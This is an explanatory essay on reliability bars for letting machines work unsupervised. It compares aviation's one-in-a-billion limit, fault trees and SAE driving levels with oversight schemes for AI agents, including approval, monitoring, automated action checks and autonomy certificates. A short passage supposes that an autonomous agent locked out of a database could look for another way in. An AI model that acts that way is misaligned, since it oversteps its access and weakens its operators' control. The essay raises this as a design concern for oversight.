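# Reliability thresholds in driving automation and aviation, and how far they apply to software agents

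## What does it mean to set a reliability bar for working without a supervisor?

A reliability bar is the standard a machine must meet before people let it work unchecked. Aviation authorities set such bars for equipment that flies aircraft, and road regulators have had to set them for cars that drive themselves. Companies and public bodies now face a similar decision about whether a person must still check the work of software agents, which typically do their tasks well most of the time. These agents are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps, using tools to do things such as edit files, send messages or make payments.

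Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *READY or Not* that an agent that is right on 80% of cases may or may not be ready, depending on whether anyone can pick out the wrong 20% and send them to a person, and on how much the extra checking costs. They tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audits, in which the agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. The agent also states how confident it is, and an oversight rule determines which answers go to a clinician. Two of the systems were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76% for agent and clinician together, the first needed human review of 39.2% of cases and the second needed 29.6%.

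Whether an agent is reliable enough depends on its role as well as its success rate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest. This agent may be useful as an assistant, where a person sees each result before it takes effect, but unacceptable when it runs unattended and every failure takes effect.

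### Three kinds of supervision

A supervisor is a person who approves an automated system's actions, monitors it, or can take over from it while it works. In a wider sense, supervision also includes reviewing the work afterwards, and an organisation can withdraw one kind of supervision while keeping another.

The strictest kind of supervision is approval before each action. Utah's first trial of AI prescription renewals, run by Doctronic, begins this way. Under the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), a licensed physician reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians still review every decision, but only afterwards. One of Doctronic's founders told Fortune (2026) that the company plans to check a random 10% after that.

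Live monitoring falls between approval and later review. A person watches the system at work and steps in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of the coding agent Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. In August 2026 the company made working without approval of each step the default on several of its subscription plans, where an automated check now screens each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment.

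Approval can stop an error before it has any effect, but it requires a human decision for every action. Monitoring works only if the person notices the error in time. Review afterwards can only stop the error from being repeated, so it suits actions that can be undone. Anthropic had its own model classify a sample of nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents. Only 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

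These figures are a reason to withdraw supervision from one class of action at a time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scheme in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, while people still review those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or low-confidence. An organisation that works this way needs a separate reliability bar for each class of action it releases from human review.

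### The four parts of a bar

A usable reliability bar has four parts: a definition of failure, a domain of use, a maximum failure rate for each severity class, and evidence. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) covers three of them, stating that a reliability claim is valid only with a well-defined failure, a well-specified operating envelope (the domain of use) and well-documented evidence. Those three are enough to report how often a system fails, but deciding whether it fails rarely enough also requires a maximum rate.

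A **failure** can be a wrong result, but Pan and colleagues also count unacceptable ways of reaching a right one, such as an unauthorised action or a breach of privacy. They count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. This is sensible, but it means an agent could hand over half its work and record no failures, which is why Chatrath and colleagues report the amount of human review alongside reliability.

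Failure is even harder to define in medicine, because the AI is usually compared with a doctor, who can also be wrong. Doctronic's proposal to Utah cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the AI's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of cases. Experts reviewed these mismatches and judged that the AI had performed better in 36.1% of them. Disagreement with a doctor therefore shows only that the AI may have failed, and counting disagreements will overstate the AI's errors in some places and miss errors it shares with the doctor.

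The **domain of use**, which driving engineers call the operational design domain, is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. Utah set a narrow domain for its AI prescription renewals. The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug and the drug is on a fixed list, which excludes controlled substances. A regulator can learn little from a failure rate measured there about new prescriptions, where the system has to choose a treatment rather than continue one. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the state handled new prescriptions in a separate pilot for acne, with a different company and its own three stages of physician review.

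A reliability bar can set a maximum failure rate for each severity class, which is a grade for how bad the effect of a failure is. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) grades harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live company database, and 10 for leaking a company's entire source code. Doctronic used a published medical scale to sort the cases in which its system and the supervising clinicians disagreed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page lists the results as "no risk", "minor risk" or "minor-to-moderate risk".

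Grades become part of a bar once somebody attaches a rate to each, and the rates are what people most often leave out. The Utah draft lists what the company must benchmark in the first phase, including how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure to reach. It does fix the number of patients in each phase, which determines how much evidence the state will have but not how good the results must be.

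Test results apply only to the exact system tested. Pan and colleagues propose that the operator retest the affected parts whenever a model, prompt, tool or workflow changes. To avoid choosing an oversight rule that only happens to suit the test cases, Chatrath and colleagues select the cheapest rule that meets the target on one set of cases, freeze it, and then test it on cases that were not used to choose it.

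People can also disagree about who should judge the evidence. Utah's medical board urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every refill. That is a fair reason to let the first phase continue, but it does not justify starting the second, which would need evidence about what the AI gets wrong when no physician reviews its decisions.

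### What "99% reliable" leaves out

A failure rate is the number of failures of a stated kind divided by the exposure, which is the amount of use over which those failures are counted. Ten misdirected payments out of 200 is a failure rate of 5%, while ten out of 200,000 is 0.005%, or one in 20,000. For a car, exposure may be measured in miles. For an agent, Pan and colleagues suggest task-hours or tool calls, and they decline to estimate any rate from collections of incident reports that don't record exposure.

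Severity changes the ranking of systems. As a simple measure of risk, Pan and colleagues multiply the probability of a violation by the average severity of the violations that occur:

risk ≈ P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

Suppose one agent makes a $10 mistake in every 50 tasks, and another makes a $5,000 mistake in every 10,000. The first costs 20 cents a task in expected losses and the second 50 cents, although the second fails 200 times less often. Expected loss is still an average, so it can hide a rare disaster among many harmless slips. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent might behave safely 99% of the time and cause catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

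Two failures are independent if one makes the other no more likely. Suppose an agent gets one payment in 100 wrong, and a second agent, checking its work, misses one wrong payment in 100. If their failures are independent, one payment in 10,000 goes out wrong. If both agents run on the same model and misread the same invoices, the checker may catch almost nothing, leaving the rate near one in 100. Pan and colleagues therefore warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without support for treating them as independent.

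These terms show how little "99% reliable" conveys. If it means 99% of tasks, an agent that does 200 tasks a day fails about twice a day. If it means 99% of tool calls, and a task takes 50 calls, the chance of a task with no faulty call is 0.99^50, or about 60%, assuming faults are independent. An agent that repairs its own mistakes would finish more tasks than this. Under either reading, the figure counts a badly formatted date and a payment to a stranger as equal failures.

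Doctronic said that its system matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune. That figure is the rate of agreement on treatment plans in a study of 500 urgent-care consultations. Agreement on the leading diagnosis was 81%. Neither figure concerns prescription renewals. In the first five months of Doctronic's renewal pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with those recommendations 91% of the time, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so 91% is not a firm estimate. But it measures agreement on individual renewal recommendations, so it should count for more than the 99.2% in a decision about renewals.

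### How high to set the maximum rate

One way to set the bar is to fix an absolute target, such as aviation's best-known one of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. An absolute target doesn't depend on how well people perform, which makes it attractive where the potential harm is grave. But somebody has to justify the number and then find a way to show that a machine meets it.

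A second way is to compare the machine's failure rate with the human benchmark, which is the failure rate of people doing the same work in the same conditions. Operators of driverless taxis compare their crash rates with those of human drivers. Anthropic made this kind of comparison before it stopped making approval of each action the default in Claude Code. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one approval request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

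Anthropic's standard was that the check be as safe as an average user clicking through requests, and the check passed easily. But that benchmark was low, and the check still let through 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if being safer than the average user is not enough for the worst severity classes.

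Regulators can compare a machine with ideal practice or with what people actually do, and the choice can decide the outcome. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes the second comparison when considering whether the prescription-renewal AI should have access to a patient's existing health record. It weighs the advantages of access against the information that clinicians across the United States routinely have when they renew prescriptions.

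The remaining way to set the bar is to ask what happens if nobody uses the machine. Doctronic relies on this argument in its proposal. It notes that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county, and that patients who cannot get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. For these patients, the alternative to an AI renewal may be no renewal. The argument has merit, but it comes from a company with a product to sell, and the alternative can change. Utah had already extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, pharmacists and others to relieve the same shortage.

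The same machine can pass on one of these grounds and fail on another. Suppose a renewal system makes a harmful error once in 500 renewals, physicians make one in 1,000, and one in 100 patients who go without a renewal is similarly harmed. The system misses an absolute target of one in 10,000 and does harm twice as often as physicians, but only a fifth as often as going without. Whether to release it then depends largely on how many of its users would otherwise have seen a physician, which can't be learned by testing the machine.

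Rabanser and colleagues looked to aviation, nuclear power and the car industry because those fields assign explicit probabilities to the worst outcomes, whereas tests of AI agents mostly measure average success. Cars and aircraft are also relevant because their engineers and regulators have had to decide when a machine may keep operating without the person who was supervising it, and have seen the results of those decisions.

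## What do the SAE driving levels specify, and do they work for software agents?

SAE International, an engineering standards body, publishes the best-known scheme for dividing work between a driver and a machine. It has six levels, numbered 0 to 5, which carmakers, regulators and journalists use to describe systems from cruise control to driverless taxis. SAE first issued the levels in 2014 as J3016 and revised them in 2021 with the International Organization for Standardization.

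### The terms behind the levels

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines every level using five terms. One of them, the **dynamic driving task**, is everything a driver does from moment to moment to operate a vehicle in traffic. It consists of steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what appears there, planning manoeuvres such as overtaking, and signalling to other road users. It excludes choosing where to go and when.

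**Object and event detection and response** means watching the road and responding to what happens on it. A system can hold its lane and keep a steady distance from the truck ahead, yet fail to react when something falls off the truck. As long as that can happen, a person has to watch the road.

The **operational design domain** (ODD), or domain of use, can be as wide as motorways in fair weather or as narrow as a single military base in daylight at up to 25 miles an hour.

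**Fallback** is the response when the system fails or the vehicle leaves its ODD. A person who performs the fallback can keep driving or bring the vehicle to a **minimal risk condition**, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A system that performs the fallback must reach that state by itself. Driving and fallback are separate abilities, so a system may drive well in a traffic jam and still need a person when a sensor fails.

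### Who steers, who watches and who takes over

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | ODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person who is ready to take over | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
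| 5 | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Automatic emergency braking is Level 0 because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's job unchanged. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, is Level 1.

General Motors' Super Cruise is a Level 2 feature. It steers and controls speed on the motorway, and the driver may take both hands off the wheel but has to watch the road the whole time. In *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (Brooke and Visnic, 2021), Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, says that Super Cruise does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, which is why it uses a camera to check that the driver is paying attention.

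A typical Level 3 feature drives the car in motorway traffic jams. The person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must take over when the system asks. If the car comes to a crash scene it cannot handle, it issues a request and keeps driving for at least several seconds while the person gets ready to steer around the scene. SAE International compares this to hearing a fire alarm without having been watching it. The person must also react to obvious faults, such as a burst tyre, even if the system gives no alert.

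A driverless taxi that works only in a mapped city centre is an example of Level 4. When a fault prevents it from driving on, it switches on its hazard lights, moves to the side of the road, parks and calls for help. An ordinary car can also have a Level 4 feature, such as one that drives on motorways. The person in the driver's seat may sleep while it is driving, and the car stops itself if nobody takes over when the motorway ends.

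A Level 5 feature could drive anywhere in its region that a typically skilled person could. It might still have to stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm, because a person would too.

### What a level does not tell you

None of the six definitions contains a failure rate. SAE International states that the document imposes no requirements and implies no judgement about performance. One Level 4 taxi could crash a hundred times as often as another, and both would still be Level 4. A level stated with its ODD supplies only one of the four parts of a reliability bar, the domain of use. It also identifies what a person still has to do, which anyone setting a bar needs to know, but it is not evidence that the machine does its own share well.

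A level describes the role a feature is designed for. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no set of tests could conclusively establish it. A Level 5 feature therefore does not drop to Level 4 when it meets a road it cannot handle. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is driving still counts as its fallback, although nobody is ready to take over.

The same rule applies to prototypes, so a taxi that its maker intends for Level 4 counts as Level 4 during road tests, even with a test driver at the wheel to prevent crashes. Philip Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021) that the SAE scheme has no separate category for road testing. He adds one, in which the vehicle drives and a trained person is responsible for safety. His category is more useful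 for deciding whether the test driver can leave, because a prototype's "Level 4" label describes what its maker hopes to achieve.

Level 4 removes the human fallback only inside the operational design domain (ODD). Airport shuttles that run on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades because their surroundings are so simple. A Level 3 feature for open roads in bad weather would need much more capable technology, despite its lower number. It is therefore hard to judge what a Level 4 vehicle can do without knowing its ODD. Level 3 and 4 features must detect the limits of their ODD and not operate beyond them. Levels 1 and 2 have no such requirement, so a driver may be able to switch on a motorway feature on a street with cross traffic.

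### Help from outside the car

A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still depend on a person elsewhere. In **remote driving**, that person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time. In **remote assistance**, the person gives the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage, but the vehicle still does all the driving.

In an interview with Brooke and Visnic, Wendling gives the example of a driverless taxi stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a double yellow line. The taxi is Level 3 if someone at the operations centre steers it around the vehicle with a joystick, and Level 4 if that person sends an instruction and the taxi carries out the manoeuvre itself.

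This distinction establishes who is driving, but it doesn't show how far safety depends on people. In another of SAE International's examples, a taxi stops for an object that seems too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the taxi's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the taxi to proceed. An assistant who misjudged the object could cause a crash, and the taxi would still be Level 4. The definition of Level 4 also doesn't limit how often a vehicle may request help. A company could remove the driver from every car and still employ many people whose mistakes affect safety, so a failure rate for its service should include their errors as well as the vehicle's.

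### Five levels for agents

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The user is whoever asked for the work, and may be another AI agent. Their five levels differ in the user's role:

- **L1, operator.** The user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on request, for instance by suggesting search terms.
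- **L2, collaborator.** The user and the agent divide the tasks between them, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- **L3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks the user for preferences and expert advice. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
- **L4, approver.** The agent contacts the user only when it cannot get past an obstacle, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
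- **L5, observer.** The user can read a log of what the agent does and press an emergency off-switch, but has no other control.

They illustrate the levels with a hypothetical agent whose model and tools stay fixed. A user asks it for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. At L1, the user looks for reports and the agent summarises them. At L5, the agent finds the data, writes the analysis code and delivers a finished report.

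The example supports their main claim that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on simple calculations. This distinction is useful because it means developers don't have to give an agent more freedom as it improves. But capability still determines which choices are safe, so the developer needs evidence of how the agent performs before choosing a high level of autonomy.

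Feng and colleagues propose **autonomy certificates** to make the choice visible to others. A certificate would state the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give an outside body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The outside body would then run its own private tests. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that a government institute, a nonprofit or a company could do this work. A developer who gave the agent a new tool, such as one that can change a database, would have to renew the certificate.

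A certificate of this kind would limit how independently an agent acts, but it would not show that the agent's actions are safe. Feng and colleagues compare an L5 agent that can earn money on its own with an L4 agent that can do so only after its user approves. They argue that the two agents pose similar risks if the user can approve with a single click.

Their proposed test for assigning a level fits poorly with their main claim. In an "assisted evaluation", the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, the testers repeat the tasks with increasing help from a user until it reaches that rate. An agent that reaches it alone is rated L5. A capable agent that its developer has designed to ask permission could therefore be rated L5, because the test measures how much help an agent needs rather than how much it is designed to seek. This makes it a weak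 test of design but a good start on a reliability threshold, which depends on knowing how much supervision an agent can do without. Somebody would still have to set the success rate and grade the failures by severity.

### A coding agent on both scales

Suppose a company uses a coding agent to fix faults in its payment software. The agent can read and edit files, run tests and release a new version to customers. The company could use it in at least five ways:

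| How the company uses the agent | Level in Feng and colleagues | Closest SAE level |
|---|---|---|
| It suggests code while a programmer writes the fix | L1, operator | 1 |
| It writes part of the fix while the programmer watches and can take over | L2, collaborator | 2 |
| It plans and writes the fix, and asks for advice on the way | L3, consultant | No close match |
| It works overnight, and contacts the programmer only if it is stuck or wants to release the fix | L4, approver | 3 or 4 |
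| It writes and releases the fix, and the programmer can only read the log or switch it off | L5, observer | 4, if it can always stop safely |

The mapping is weakest when the agent works overnight. If the agent is working on a separate copy of the software, it can safely wait until morning for an answer. This is like SAE Level 4, and the programmer's answer is like remote assistance. If the agent is halfway through a change to the live payment database, someone may have to finish or reverse the change at once, which is like Level 3. Feng and colleagues' L4 covers both situations, although the programmer can safely be unavailable overnight only in the first.

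The two schemes also differ in how the system responds to obstacles. An SAE Level 4 or 5 vehicle that cannot continue must bring itself to a minimal risk condition. Feng and colleagues describe an L5 agent as one that keeps trying solutions until one works, or changes its approach to avoid the obstacle. An agent locked out of a database could therefore look for another way in. A company that wants its agent to stop and wait would have to specify this separately, because the label "L5" does not imply it.

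The SAE scale has no level where a person approves each action, because a moving car cannot wait for someone to authorise every turn of the wheel. Such approval also fits poorly on the agent scale. The physicians who check each of the first 250 prescription renewals in Utah's trial are approvers in the ordinary sense, but at L4, called "user as approver", the user approves only certain actions. A reader who saw that label on a certificate could easily expect much closer supervision than the agent would receive.

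The SAE levels also assume that someone else has chosen the destination. A coding agent often makes choices of that kind itself, such as whether to change one line or rewrite a whole module. Feng and colleagues' levels handle this better because they account for who makes the plan. Because an agent often makes these choices, its ODD is also harder to define than a car's.

The SAE rule that a level belongs to a feature rather than to a whole vehicle carries over well to software agents. The same car can have a Level 2 motorway feature and a Level 4 parking feature. The company could likewise let its agent edit test files unattended but require approval for every release. A single level for the whole agent would hide that difference.

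### Criticism of the levels, and the best reply

Stayton and Stilgoe (2020), in *It's Time to Rethink Levels of Automation for Self-Driving Vehicles*, argue that a scheme meant to give engineers clarity now serves developers far more than the public. They object that the numbered levels suggest that automation advances step by step, replaces people directly and is better at higher levels. SAE International rejects this reading and describes the levels as nominal, meaning that the numbers name categories without ranking them. The history of deployment supports SAE's view, since the first vehicle in commercial use, according to Robohub's *NHTSA/SAE's levels of robocars may be contributing to highway deaths*, was a slow shuttle with no controls for a driver, which would be Level 4.

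People widely use the levels as a ranking despite the disclaimer, according to *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with seven experts and a study of how carmakers and the media describe automation. Kim and colleagues also object that a single number combines what a system can do, and where, with what the person must do. SAE International concedes that it merged the two for simplicity, and asks people to state the ODD along with the level.

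It is less clear how much the levels confuse the public. Kim and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of European consumers believed they could already buy a self-driving car, when not even a Level 3 car was on sale in Europe. But they also found that the owner's manuals for Level 2 systems leave out the levels and use brand names, such as Autopilot and ProPilot Assist. Those names alone could explain much of the confusion.

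Koopman criticizes the levels on safety grounds. In *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), he warns that a feature is unlikely to be safe if it does only the minimum that Level 2 or Level 3 requires. *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024) discusses cars that make turns at junctions while a driver supervises. These are Level 2, like a car that only follows its lane, but Koopman argues that drivers will struggle to stay alert in a car that makes almost no mistakes. He wants regulators to call such features Level 2+ and treat them like Level 3.

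Wendling had already rejected that label, telling Brooke and Visnic, "There are no in-betweens!" She is right that, by definition, a person either has to watch the road or does not, and a half-level would blur that distinction. But Koopman's point still holds, because drivers of two cars can have the same duty and find it much harder to perform in one car than in the other. A regulator can act on that difference without changing the levels.

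Koopman would leave the SAE levels to engineers and give the public words that describe the driver's job: assistive, supervised, automated and autonomous, plus road testing. These words are easier to understand than the numbers, but they can also mislead. He places SAE Level 3 mostly under "supervised", where the driver must monitor the road continuously, although SAE International says a Level 3 user need not supervise.

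Wendling herself gives the best reply to the critics. She describes J3016 as a convention, written for engineers, that could have been different but is comprehensive and consistent, and she notes that people could not have these arguments without its vocabulary. Kim and colleagues, despite their criticism, accept that a clearly better scheme is hard to propose. Wendling's reply is a convincing defence of a shared language, but it does not support a company or regulator that treats a level as evidence of safety. SAE International does not defend that use either.

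Agent levels can be misused in the same way. Feng and colleagues write that more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent, yet they number their levels from 1 to 5, and a developer could easily advertise L5 as the best. Kim and colleagues recommend describing a system's capabilities and domain separately from the person's responsibilities. A company could do this for an agent by stating, for each class of action, who approves or monitors it, where the agent may take it, and what happens if nobody answers a request for help. The company would still have to state a maximum failure rate, which neither set of levels provides.

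## Where does aviation's one-in-a-billion figure come from?

Aviation regulators set a maximum probability for each severity class of aircraft system failure, while the SAE driving levels set no such limits. The strictest limit is one in a billion (10^-9) per flight hour, and it applies to failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, publishes the one-in-a-billion figure in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular that describes one acceptable way to comply with a regulation. The regulation requires only that a catastrophic failure be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. An appendix to the circular traces the figure to the British regulators who certified Concorde, the supersonic airliner.

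### From Concorde to one in a billion

In the 1960s the British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. They roughly estimated that 10% of these accidents came from hazards in the design of aircraft systems. From this they reasoned that Concorde's systems should cause a severe accident less than once in ten million hours:

10^-6 × 10% = 10^-7 per flight hour

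This limit covered all of Concorde's catastrophic system failures added together, which made it hard to use. A manufacturer had to analyse every hazard and total the results before it could tell whether any one part of the design was good enough. When the regulators copied the Concorde requirements into Britain's general rules, they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

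10^-7 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

A **failure condition** is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all pitch control. The limit applies to all the causes of that state combined.

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft was an assumption. If an aircraft had 1,000, each exactly at the limit, its systems alone would cause a severe accident every million hours, which is the rate the British started from for all causes. The one-in-a-billion figure began as a comparison with the accident record of the time, not as an absolute target. The FAA had a similar aim when it adopted the British approach in 1982. Aircraft were gaining more systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and the FAA wanted to keep those systems from making such accidents more likely.

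The FAA has kept the values derived for Concorde because it considers aircraft's safety record in service acceptable. That record is good evidence for aviation's whole method of certifying systems, but it cannot show that 10^-9 is a better choice than 10^-8. The International Federation of Airworthiness notes that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also plans to apply 10^-9 to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas, although the assumption of 100 failure conditions behind the figure describes a typical large aircraft.

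### A limit for each severity class

The FAA uses five severity classes:

| Severity class | Effect on the aircraft | Effect on passengers and others | Effect on the flight crew | Allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | None | Inconvenience | None | No limit |
| Minor | Slight loss of capability or safety margin | Physical discomfort | Slightly more work | "Probable": about 10^-3 or less |
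| Major | Significant loss of capability or safety margin | Physical distress, possibly injuries | Discomfort or significantly more work | "Remote": about 10^-5 or less |
| Hazardous | Large loss of capability or safety margin | Serious or fatal injury to a small number of people | Distress or overload, so that the crew cannot be relied on | "Extremely remote": about 10^-7 or less |
| Catastrophic | Usually destroyed | Multiple deaths | Death or incapacitation | "Extremely improbable": about 10^-9 or less |

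The limit becomes 100 times stricter with each class from minor to catastrophic. The words in quotation marks come from the regulation and have their own definitions. A probable failure condition will occur at least once in the life of each aircraft. An extremely remote one may occur a few times across the combined lives of all aircraft of that type, and an extremely improbable one is not expected to occur at all.

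The limits are approximate because engineers rarely know component failure rates precisely. For the two strictest classes, the FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit. For minor failures, it requires no calculation because ordinary industry practice already meets the standard.

In August 2024 the FAA revised both the circular and the underlying regulation. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) standardised the criteria for assessing the systems of large aircraft, including flight controls and engines. The revision also added the "hazardous" class, which European regulators already used.

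### Why no single failure may be catastrophic

Besides meeting the limits, engineers must assume that any single part will fail during any one flight, and must design the aircraft so that the failure is not catastrophic. This applies even if the manufacturer can show that the part almost never fails.

The rule protects well against errors in estimated failure rates. An engineer may believe that a part fails once in ten billion hours and be wrong by a factor of 1,000. If the aircraft can survive without the part, this mistake need not cause a crash. British regulators relied on the same principle for Concorde and never applied their 10^-9 figure to a single failure with a catastrophic outcome.

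If a manufacturer cannot show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. Two computers therefore count as two safeguards only if the manufacturer has evidence that one cause will not disable both.

The FAA allows narrow exceptions. It will disregard a failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not happen, but the manufacturer may not use a probability to show this. Separate regulations cover some other failures, such as an engine rotor that breaks up and bursts through its casing.

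### A fault tree with two channels

A **fault tree** is a diagram that starts with a failure condition and works down to the events that could cause it. If several events must all happen to cause the failure, engineers multiply their probabilities, provided the events are independent. If any one event is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when all of them are small.

Suppose an aircraft has two computers, either of which can control its pitch. Losing both is catastrophic. Each computer fails once in 100,000 hours, an average flight lasts 2.5 hours, and both computers are working at take-off. The calculation has three steps:

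1. The chance that one computer fails during a flight is 10^-5 × 2.5 = 2.5 × 10^-5.
2. The chance that both fail is (2.5 × 10^-5)^2 = 6.25 × 10^-10 per flight.
3. Dividing by 2.5 hours gives 2.5 × 10^-10 per flight hour.

This is a quarter of the limit for the failure condition, so the computers together meet it, even though each one fails 10,000 times as often as the limit allows.

The result changes if the second computer is a standby that can fail without anyone noticing, which the FAA calls a **latent failure**. If mechanics test the standby every 1,000 hours, the chance that it has already failed may reach 10^-5 × 1,000, or one in 100. The chance of losing both computers then rises to 10^-5 × 10^-2 = 10^-7 per flight hour, 100 times the limit. Testing every ten hours would bring it back to 10^-9. Where practical, the FAA prefers equipment that detects and reports a failure over periodic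 checks by mechanics or crew.

Now suppose both computers draw power from one supply, which fails once in ten million hours. The tree gains a second branch, because losing the supply disables both computers. That branch contributes 10^-7 per flight hour, 400 times as much as the two computers failing separately. A third computer on the same supply would hardly help. A supply 1,000 times more reliable would bring the total within the limit, but the design would still break the rule against single failures.

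Manufacturers carry out a common mode analysis to check that the two computers would fail independently. They look for design errors, manufacturing faults and other causes that could make both fail.

### What the figure does not mean

The FAA states that its probabilities are not goals or expectations for the accident rate. The limit of 10^-9 applies to one failure condition, and an aircraft may have many. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft of one type that each fly 60,000 hours would fly 60 million hours in total. A single failure condition at the limit has about a 6% chance of occurring in that fleet. With 100 conditions at the limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures would be six. The accident rate also includes accidents unrelated to equipment failure.

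The numbers apply only to "statistically controllable" hazards. The clearest examples are part failures whose rates engineers can estimate from records of similar parts. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics, so specialists judge separately whether people could carry out the actions the design requires of them.

A calculated probability that meets 10^-9 is also not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. Suppose a manufacturer calculates that a combination of faults will occur once in ten billion hours, but it has already occurred twice on aircraft with similar equipment. The calculation is probably wrong, perhaps because the faults are not independent, and the FAA would not accept it alone as proof that the failure is extremely improbable. The FAA generally expects engineering judgement to support the numbers.

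Engineers calculate the 10^-9 probability from component failure rates, which they can observe. No one has observed a rate that low before approving an aircraft, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

The FAA also prevents manufacturers from making a risk look smaller by averaging it over a long flight. Suppose a fault matters only during landing and has a probability of 5 × 10^-9 per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10^-10 per hour, which would meet the one-in-a-billion limit. For such faults, the FAA divides the probability per flight by one hour instead, which gives 5 × 10^-9 per hour and exceeds the limit.

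This precaution would be just as useful for software agents. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions. A company that divided its agent's irreversible mistakes by all its tool calls would get a rate about 125 times lower than if it divided them by only the calls that could do irreversible harm.

### Why software has no failure rate

Physical parts break and wear out at different times, so engineers can estimate how often a given kind of part fails. Code does not wear out, but a mistake in a program is in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the inputs that trigger it arise. The FAA calls such a mistake an error rather than a failure, although an error can cause failures. The failure rates in its calculations are for hardware.

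Engineers traditionally found errors by testing a system exhaustively. For complex systems, this may be impossible because nobody can identify every state the system could be in, or impractical because it would take too many tests. Manufacturers of such systems instead use **development assurance**, which is planned work throughout the design to find and correct errors. The worse the possible effects of an error, the more rigorous this work must be.

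ARP4754, an industry standard from SAE International, covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. Engineers use it with a companion standard, ARP4761, to assess how dangerous a malfunction would be and assign a **development assurance level**. DO-178C, from the aviation standards body RTCA, sets out the work each level requires for software. The five levels correspond to the five severity classes, from A for catastrophic effects to E for no safety effect.

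Traceability is a central part of this work. Engineers derive each detailed requirement from a more general one and check that it serves the general one. They can then explain why each part of the program exists by pointing to the requirement it meets.

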